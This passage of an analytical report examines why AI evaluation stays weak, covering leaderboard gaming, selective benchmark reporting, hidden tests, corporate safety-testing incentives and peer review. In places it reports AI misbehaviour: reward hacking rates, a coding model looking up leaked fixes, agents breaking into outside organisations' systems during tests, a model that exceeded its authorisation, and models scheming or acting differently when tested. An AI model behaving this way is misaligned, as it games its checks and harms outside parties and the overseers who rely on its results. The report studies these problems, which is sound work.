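New votes largely remove the effect of luck, since a lucky score will drift back towards the model's true level, but developers who tested more versions still benefit from having had more to choose from. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, including those of withdrawn models, and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. The September policy does neither, and the site still sends the results of unreleased models privately to their developers.

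Of the four explanations of why weak evaluation persists, individual rewards fit this case best. Reporting how many versions were tested takes almost no effort, so a lack of better methods can't explain why developers leave it out. If every developer agreed to submit a single version, each could still gain by secretly testing ten (about 30 points in the example above). Such an agreement would probably last only if the site enforced it.

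### Llama 4

More votes also don't help when the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a possible reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one available to users.

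The score was weak evidence about the version people could download, even if it was accurate for the version Meta entered, because leaderboard readers couldn't know how much the two differed. This is a more serious problem than picking the best of several versions, where users at least get the winning model. LMArena's September policy says the leaderboard will include only publicly available models.

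### Which benchmarks developers mention

A developer has even more freedom in a product announcement than on a leaderboard, because it can choose the tests as well as the model. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and the scores contain some random error, each model will lead on about ten. A developer that reports only the benchmarks its own model won will have a table in which its model leads on every test.

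*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which benchmarks 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models released in 2025. The announcements for 112 of the models mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

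In the academic papers that Koch and colleagues studied, researchers concentrated on a few datasets. Product announcements show a very different pattern, probably because they don't have to satisfy reviewers.

Baack and colleagues also found that developers describe the same benchmark as testing different abilities, depending on the story they want to tell. They conclude that benchmarks in announcements now serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to construct a story of progress and position themselves in the market. Benchmark authors also increasingly work in industry. Across the sample, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities, compared with 49.3% and 33.0% for benchmarks published in 2025.

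There is stronger evidence that these announcements are hard to compare than there is about why. The percentages count every benchmark once, so a test that appeared in one release counts as much as GPQA Diamond, and a typical announcement might still consist mostly of familiar tests. The sample also includes models that produce images, audio and video, which need their own tests. Most importantly, the data contain only the results that developers chose to mention. Showing that developers hide bad results would require running the benchmarks they left out and finding that their models do worse on them.

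Baack and colleagues left out model cards, another name for system cards, because they were studying how companies advertise capabilities to the general public. Most safety results appear in those cards, so the 63.2% figure can't be applied to safety benchmarks.

### How test settings move the score

Two developers that report scores on the same benchmark may have run it with different settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an Epoch AI analysis of four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond. The packages differed in how they worded the prompts and in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The same model scored from 74% to 80%, depending on the configuration.

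The differences are larger for agents, which need a scaffold. This is the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it works through a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI says developers rarely disclose many of the settings that affect results.

The largest differences came from the companies that host openly available models. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some companies cut replies short or passed on the wrong settings. These errors look accidental and would mostly lower scores, so they aren't evidence that developers inflate their results.

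A developer that doesn't disclose its evaluation settings can try several and report only the highest score. Testing four prompt wordings at three temperatures produces 12 scores for a single model, and the developer may sincerely believe that the highest comes from the right configuration. Leaving out the settings also makes an inflated score harder to challenge. If an outsider gets 74% where the developer announced 80%, the cause could be a different prompt, a faulty server or the developer's choice of a flattering configuration.

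Missing tasks can have a similar effect. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems, citing "infrastructure challenges". If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full benchmark would be 67%. OpenAI reported how many problems it ran, so readers could calculate this.

Corrections also tend to arrive after most of the attention has passed. A small programming model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench and attracted a lot of interest in its first few days. An independent developer then found that the test environment mistakenly contained the projects' later history, including the fixes, and that the model had looked them up.

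### Why hidden tests might help

If developers train for the tests they know about, an evaluator could respond by keeping its tests secret. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when secrecy would lead developers to improve their models more broadly. In their game, the evaluator acts for society, which cares about many tasks, but it knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator announces how it will test, and the developer then trains the model it expects to score best.

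If an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed public list can guarantee the best result for society when some important tasks are missing from it. This holds even if no test questions leak, because the developer can train for a type of task without seeing the questions.

Suppose the evaluator instead draws one task at random from those it knows and doesn't reveal which. The developer will train for every task it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

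Suppose society cares equally about tasks A and B, but the evaluator knows only about A. The developer divides its effort between the two tasks, and its score on each task is the square root of the share of effort it spends on that task. Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that the hidden test is B.

| Developer's p | Score on A | Score on B | Average for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
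| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The evaluator never tests B, but society gets a better model because the developer thinks the evaluator might test it. This benefit depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. A developer that correctly guesses the test is narrow will train narrowly, even if the test is secret.

Testing one random task also gives a very noisy score, since a model may be good at most tasks and bad at the one drawn. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a large pool, the standard deviation of the average is about σ/√k, where σ now measures how much the model's scores vary between tasks. More tasks make the score more reliable, but they also teach the developer more about the evaluator's pool if the tasks become known after each round. With N tasks in the world, Truong and colleagues show that after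 t rounds the loss to society is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. The next table uses 400 tasks and a σ of 20 points.

| Tasks per round | Random error of the score | Limit on the loss after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 2% of 4B | 20% of 4B |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% of 4B | 50% of 4B |
| 16 | 5 points | 29% of 4B | 80% of 4B |

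These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the proof assumes that the developer knows every task and starts with accurate beliefs about which ones matter. They still illustrate the tradeoff evaluators face, because the tests that give the most reliable scores also reveal the most.

Truong and colleagues propose continually changing what the test covers. Evaluators could use audits or users' reports of failures to find gaps in the test, then add tasks to fill them, so what developers learned in earlier rounds goes out of date. The faster an evaluator does this, the more tasks it can safely reveal. The worst combination is to publish everything and update rarely, which the researchers say many benchmarks do.

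Simulations based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, compared hidden tests with published ones. They used eight underlying skills estimated from those results, and the simulated evaluator had tasks that tested only four. When the simulated developer knew about most of the skills and had enough data, hidden tests brought it close to the best outcome for society, while published tests did not. However, the simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the simulations are weak evidence of how real companies would respond.

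Chatbot Arena offers some evidence on leakage. Its users keep writing new prompts, so it works a bit like a constantly changing hidden test. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Developers that run their own models can see the prompts users send to them, and testing more versions lets them see more. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

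To test whether training on Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, using an AI model to compare the replies with those of a Llama model. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copy trained with 70% Arena data scored slightly lower than the one trained without any (65.9% against 66.5%). LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set with no human votes, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at this kind of prompt without becoming more knowledgeable.

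Developers can still pick their best attempt when tests are hidden, and hidden tests can make the problem worse. A test with 16 random tasks has an error of about 5 points in the example above, so the best of ten equal models would gain nearly 8 points from luck. An evaluator would need to limit private attempts as well as hide the tasks. Hidden tests are also harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, so the public has to trust whoever runs them.

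### Do safety scores have the same problem?

None of these studies measured selective reporting of safety scores. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the reply they prefer, and their preferences may have little to do with safety. Epoch AI's examples are tests of science and programming. Truong and colleagues suggest that hidden tests would be especially useful for AI safety, where many dangers are still unknown, but their simulations use only exam questions. The closest thing to direct evidence is Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the shifting comparisons in Google's safety report.

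The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe versions of a model, each of which fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests. The developer tests each version on 100 prompts and reports the best result. If the failures are independent, the best version will fail on only about two prompts on average, so the developer would report a refusal rate of about 98% instead of 95%. In practice, the gain would be smaller if versions of the same model fail on many of the same prompts, as they probably do. A larger test would also reduce the gain, to about a third of a percentage point with 10,000 prompts.

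Developers' incentive to report scores selectively depends on who sees them. A public safety leaderboard, like the one from Artificial Analysis, gives developers a ranking to compete for. A refusal rate deep inside a system card probably attracts fewer customers than first place on Chatbot Arena, so developers may be less tempted to report it selectively.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, a company can benefit from a low score if a high one would oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold can move scores on ordinary programming tasks by 11 to 15 points. If the effect is similar in dangerous-capability tests, a company that uses a weak scaffold could conclude that its model is less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone with a better one. This could happen without any intent to mislead, since building a good scaffold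 takes work and the company has little reason to do more of it once the model has scored below the limit.

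## Why companies' own safety testing stays limited

A developer decides which tests to run, how long to spend on them, who may try the model and what would count as a reason not to release it before there are any results to report selectively. These decisions matter because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

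### What a developer gains and loses by testing

A hypothetical example shows why a sensible company might test too little. Another round of testing would cost the company $2 million, mostly through delay, and has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault would cost $10 million. Leaving it in would cost the company $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and other people $200 million. On average, the extra testing would therefore save the company only $1 million, less than the testing costs, but would save other people $10 million.

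benefit to the company = 0.05 × (30 − 10) = $1 million

benefit to everyone = 0.05 × (30 + 200 − 10) = $11 million

The company skips the test, even though the test's value to society is more than five times its price. It would run the test if the fault would cost the company itself more than $50 million. Liability, customers, reputation and staff matter because they can turn harm to other people into a loss for the company.

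Companies test the safety of their own models unevenly. A company has good reason to look for faults that its customers would soon notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files, and less reason to look for dangers to other people. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The report describes "gaping holes" in the dangerous-capability tests of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

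A company that takes longer to test a model risks letting a competitor release first. But releasing too soon can also be costly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Testing may also need to finish well before the release date, because employees use new models first. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely.

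Outsiders who test an unreleased model can find faults the company missed, and buyers have more reason to trust their findings than the company's. But these testers could also leak trade secrets or publish results the company would rather keep private. So far, companies have mostly decided whom to let in, though that is changing. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

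Publishing involves a similar tradeoff. A detailed report gives rivals, journalists and lawyers more to quote than a brief one. But business customers want to know what they are buying, and a company can hardly build a reputation for safety without showing some evidence. Manheim complains in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that many AI firms release too little for users and policymakers to understand what the firms evaluated.

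Somebody also has to decide how a bad result should affect the release. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. It also found that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and that xAI has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its release decisions. These findings suggest that the people who make this decision are often the same people who would have to explain a delay to investors.

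Employees can push for more safety testing by objecting, resigning or going to the press, but companies have some power over them. The institute's report criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops people from criticising a company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #190* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers without giving a good explanation. This is a blogger's summary, and the reasons may have had nothing to do with safety, but employees who don't know the reasons may still become more cautious about speaking out.

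Liability is the hardest of these pressures to assess. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they say chatbots encouraged, which gives both companies a reason to test how their models behave in such conversations. But a test report can also be evidence in court that the company knew about a problem. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to fix a fault but write less about it, or to run a test only if it intends to act on the result.

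### Who pays for a safer model

Many AI companies reach their customers through other businesses, which changes who bears the consequences of an accident. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's.

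The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, does extra safety training of its own if it wants to, and competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The provider uses n units of safety data, and the firm adds k. More data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns set by β. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's task less well than the firm's own data do. The parameter a represents costs that no amount of data can remove, and b represents the cost of having too little data.

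A firm keeps adding data until the next piece costs more than it saves. If data cost λ each and A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, the firm stops at

k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its competitors. The firm gains from this, but the industry as a whole does not, because the customers only move from one firm to another. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

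The table below uses Tsoy's formulas for firms with moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical) and β = 1. It shows the total safety data behind each firm's product, as a percentage of the level that two competing firms would choose.

| Competing firms | Level each firm chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
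| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 4 | 87 | 62 | 93 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Firms in all three rows choose more safety than would be best for the industry. But with two or four firms, they still choose less than would be best when customers' gains from trade are also counted. The level of safety they choose also falls by a third as the number of firms rises from two to ten, because each firm sells less and so has less to lose from an accident. The model therefore does not show that more competition always makes AI safer.

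The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety training helps every firm, but it has already spent the money by the time it negotiates the fees, and it gets only a share φ of what the firms gain. As long as the firms also do some training themselves and pay by subscription,

provider's level / best level = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider does 25% of the optimal amount of training. If the four firms in the table paid for each word processed instead, it would do about 19%. The firms would be willing to pay for more training as a group, but each bargains separately, so none of them offers to.

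This underinvestment doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe, because a firm that does its own safety training makes up the difference. The loss is then mostly duplicated effort, since each firm repeats work that the provider could have done once. The danger is greater when firms do no safety training, because their customers then depend entirely on the provider.

Tsoy also finds that safety doesn't change if a regulator shifts part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, because the provider just raises its fees. Adding new liability does increase safety training if that training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and everyone spends less.

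The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of many safety evaluations. "Investment" in the model means training data, not testing, and there is nothing to test because everyone already knows how safe each product is. Real firms don't know this and have no reason to pay more for safety they can't see, so weak tests should make the provider's underinvestment worse.

Products differ enough for buyers to care. iAfrica reports that the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes such comparisons will start a "race to the top". This is roughly what the model would predict if buyers could suddenly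 see what they were getting.

### Tests that serve as advertising and as policy evidence

Companies may also run many tests and still learn little about safety if they are rewarded for the wrong kind of test. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht distinguishes tests of capability (what a model can do) from tests of propensity (what it tends to do). Writing when OpenAI's o1 was recent, he argued that the press and developers both preferred dramatic results about capability.

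A story that a model can deceive its makers is almost as newsworthy if it happens in 1% of trials as in 50%, so careful measurement of the rate attracts little attention. A frightening result also makes the developer's product look capable. For example, a model that could help hackers must be good at programming. Developers can promote such results by choosing which testers get access and which findings go into the system card.

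Companies have a reason to want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, because they have promised to add safeguards if scores reach a certain level. The most convenient result for a company is one that impresses readers but stays below that level.

Leicht argues that the rewards have shifted what people measure, but doesn't count tests of each type, so the essay doesn't show how large the shift is. Li and colleagues' catalogue of agent benchmarks gives the argument some support, since tests of agents' own tendencies appeared only in 2025 and 2026. But these tests may also have appeared late because tendencies are harder to measure. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and nobody can list all the situations it will meet in use.

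Leicht also complains that people interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes against its users when testers give it a strong reason to, worried readers conclude that the model is dangerous, while sceptics reply that the testers all but told it to scheme. Until people agree on what such a result means, they can't agree on a score at which a company must stop, so the company remains free to release the model.

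Leicht also argues that testing can become harmful if the results have no consequences. Alarming results either show a present danger, which makes releasing the models a scandal, or show only where the technology is heading, which makes the alarm exaggerated. He believed the second. Either way, each time a model is released after an alarming result and causes no visible damage, the next alarming result becomes easier to ignore.

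Policymakers read these results too. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that companies use evaluations to sell products, present them as a way to govern AI, and cite them as evidence for or against regulation. They think evaluations have taken on the authority of technical standards, such as those for medical devices, without deserving it.

The American government defines a technical standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process". Experts and affected groups usually negotiate a standard before anyone tests whether a product meets it. In AI, a company can write a test, run it on its own model and announce the result before anyone has agreed on what the model should achieve. Since there are many tests and little agreement on which are appropriate, the company can also choose the ones that suit it.

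Abdu and Jacobs give as one example Dario Amodei's testimony to the US Senate. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the science of testing planes and cars, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs interpret his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving companies' own experts in charge.

Amodei's claim was convenient for his company but also true. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and then found that around 30% of its tasks were broken, and programming is much easier to test than safety. Abdu and Jacobs' evidence is mostly companies' public statements, which show how companies want people to see their tests. It doesn't show that any company designed a test to avoid regulation.

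Companies have a reason to be careful about what they measure, because both customers and lawmakers can use safety test results. A company that publishes a bad result may lose customers and give lawmakers an argument for regulating it, and it can avoid both risks by not running the test.

### How much companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year, using 37 indicators in the latest edition. Its risk assessment category covers the testing a company has done on its main models, including tests by outsiders.

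| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Four companies' overall grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. Small changes mean little, because the reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and one of the seven was new. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is more reliable.

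The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish bad safety practice from bad disclosure, since companies control most of the evidence. An F for risk assessment may mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran tests without disclosing them. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Two of the indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views more than safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

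Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' transparency on 100 indicators since 2023. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). Much of this drop may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The 2025 average is a useful measure of how little companies disclosed that year, but it is weak evidence that they disclosed less than before.

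The people who do this scoring are fairly close to the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that one of them took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

Stanford University concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. That counts against the idea that competition forces every developer into the same secrecy. Incentives could still matter, because they differ between companies. A developer that sells to banks, for example, will get more questions about its testing than one that sells an image generator to the public.

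Companies sometimes publish safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it made the model available in March 2025. A late card can still help researchers, but not people who must decide on release day whether to adopt the model.

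Companies also control what their researchers publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Protecting trade secrets is a normal reason for such rules, but the rules can also delay papers that would embarrass the company, and outsiders can't tell which papers a company has held back.

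There is also good evidence that some companies take safety testing seriously. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do research unaided or scheme against their users, and credits OpenAI with strong external testing. Both companies' system cards include results that make new models look worse than earlier ones. A company that cared only about sales would have left out many of these results, unless it thought candour would help sales.

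In 2026, both companies also disclosed serious accidents during their own tests. Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, describes an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

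These disclosures are less voluntary than they look. Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic made its announcement two weeks after Hugging Face's, although the breaches it disclosed dated back to April. The timing fits either a company that searched its records after a rival's accident or one that expected somebody else to find out. In either case, the failures had victims outside the company, which made them harder to keep secret than a failed test that harmed nobody.

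### When a bad result stops a release

Several companies once promised to stop development if tests produced certain results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

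This argument has some force, since a company that paused alone would lose money and influence, and the danger would remain if another company released a similar model a month later. But AI companies nearly always have a competitor close behind, so a pledge that makes an exception for this case would seldom apply. The exception also makes testing less important, because a dangerous result would seldom require a pause.

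OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets their report as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have said they could support a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute notes their heavy condition that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. That looks like lock-in, but the insistence on verification suggests they expect somebody to cheat. If so, individual rewards also play a role, and a pause would last only if it were enforced.

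Governments have so far provided some of the clearest examples of restraint. In the order against Claude Fable 5, the government's concern was the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the developer had no comparable commercial reason to limit. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes how OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July.

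OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company's own tests stopping a release. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to stop, and the company gave up weeks of sales of its best model.

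Several things made this decision easier. An agent that oversteps its authority can damage the systems of the customer who pays for it, so the fault was a commercial problem as well as an ethical one. OpenAI had also just dealt with the attack on Hugging Face and knew how much harm another incident could do. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and the delay was short, since by early December Zvi Mowshowitz was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

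In terms of the made-up example, OpenAI would have lost an unusual amount from the fault and unusually little by waiting. That suggests internal testing is most likely to stop a release when the fault would hurt customers or the company, people outside would soon notice it, and the company can fix it without losing its place in the market. Testing should be least likely to stop a release when the risk is a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers. One case can't establish this, and OpenAI's staff may have held the model back simply because they thought releasing it would be wrong.

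Internal tests may also matter more often than the public record shows. If a company finds a fault early and retrains the model without announcing it, there is no cancelled launch to report, and outsiders can't tell that the company ever tested for the fault.

Manheim argues that information has no value unless it could change what somebody does, so companies need clear rules for acting on their test results. Leicht suggests attaching a recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". The recommendation needn't come from the testers. If companies published these recommendations next to their release decisions, anyone could count how often they had released a model against the advice.

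## How peer review lets weak evidence through

A company can publish test results without anyone's approval, but a researcher who wants a conference paper has to persuade reviewers. Reviewers are therefore the outsiders best placed to keep weak evidence out of the academic record. They stop some of it but let a lot through, partly because they see only the written paper and partly because they don't object to some visible faults.

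### From submission to decision

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a 6 May deadline for full papers. Reviewers had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, to review them. Each paper's area chair then wrote a first assessment. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to answer them. Two weeks of discussion followed, and the conference scheduled its decisions for 24 September.

In four weeks a reviewer can check whether the argument makes sense, whether the authors compared their method with the obvious alternatives, and whether the tables support the abstract's claims. It is much harder to find out how many versions the authors tried before the one in the table, or whether test questions leaked into the training data. Some authors supply code, but Chu and colleagues' testers allowed up to four hours to get one safety benchmark running, and a reviewer usually has several papers to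 read.

Faults in research can be hard to detect from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) cites an audit that checked the output of automated research systems for faults such as leaked data and results picked after the fact. An auditor judged 53.7% of the test cases correctly from the manuscript alone, and 81.5% when also given the records of the work. The audit's researchers constructed the test cases, so these percentages may not carry over to ordinary papers.

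The number of papers has grown fast, with NeurIPS submissions rising from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026) have published their 2026 submission counts, as has CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, in Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

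| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

AAAI, which covers all of AI, may be the largest AI conference, but its size depends on when one counts submissions. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by its programme chairs, mentions more than 30,000 abstracts and nearly 26,000 papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives nearly 29,000 submissions, of which 22,977 went to full review after AAAI removed those that broke its rules.

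Most reviewers are also authors, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers, and the load on each reviewer is less alarming than these totals. At ICLR, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, so at three reviews per paper, each would write about three. According to Verma, AAAI's committee tripled in a year when submissions roughly doubled.

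Inexperience is the greater problem. To fill 1,663 area chair positions, one for every 13 papers, NeurIPS had to recruit many first-time area chairs who had nominated themselves. The conference's chairs also warn that reviewers may not know the newer topics well. They noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Authors who argue persistently can therefore get a better score without changing the reviewer's mind.

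### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%). In 2021, when the conference was more than five times the size, the organisers repeated the experiment on 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

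Conferences reject most papers, so even two committees that chose at random would usually agree. If each accepted 23% of papers at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 35%, of all papers. The real committees' disagreement rate of 23% was lower, but not by much. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and in 2014 the share was more than half.

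A conference that always rejected 54% of its papers and tossed a coin for the other 46% would reproduce the 2021 results. It would accept 23% of papers, two of its committees would disagree on 23%, and half the accepted list would change each time it repeated the process. Real papers don't divide neatly into two groups, but the example shows what an author can gain from improving a rejected paper.

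Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted. If the author keeps submitting it unchanged, it will need two attempts on average and has a seven in eight chance of getting in within three. A month of extra experiments that raised the chance to 60% would reduce the average to 1.67 attempts. With a large conference deadline roughly every four months, that saves about six weeks of waiting, but the author could have spent the month on another paper. Honest experiments can also lower the paper's chances, since a stronger comparison may eliminate the gain it reports.

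But authors don't know which group their paper is in. In the imaginary conference, about 70% of rejected papers have no chance of acceptance unless they are revised, and a rejected paper resubmitted unchanged has a 15% chance on average. So authors still have a reason to strengthen their evidence, but that reason is weakest for the decent, borderline papers that would be easiest to make sound.

Two committees can disagree about a paper without either making a mistake, because competent people can differ about which problems matter. They can also agree because both accept the same weak evaluation. When Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers, those with better scores went on to get more citations. They concluded that the process was good at spotting poor papers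 and bad at spotting good ones. Citations measure influence rather than soundness, but these findings fit the imaginary conference fairly well.

### A winner that loses on most tasks

One common fault is visible to any reviewer in the results table. A paper reports scores on several tasks, averages them and claims the state of the art for the method with the best average. Oh (2026) argues in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that readers take such a claim to mean that the method leads by a meaningful amount, on most tasks, and not just because of its scores on one or two of them.

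In this made-up example, model A has the better average:

| Task | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| 2 | 70 | 71 | −1 |
| 3 | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| 4 | 72 | 73 | −1 |
| 5 | 68 | 69 | −1 |
| Average | 73.0 | 69.8 | +3.2 |

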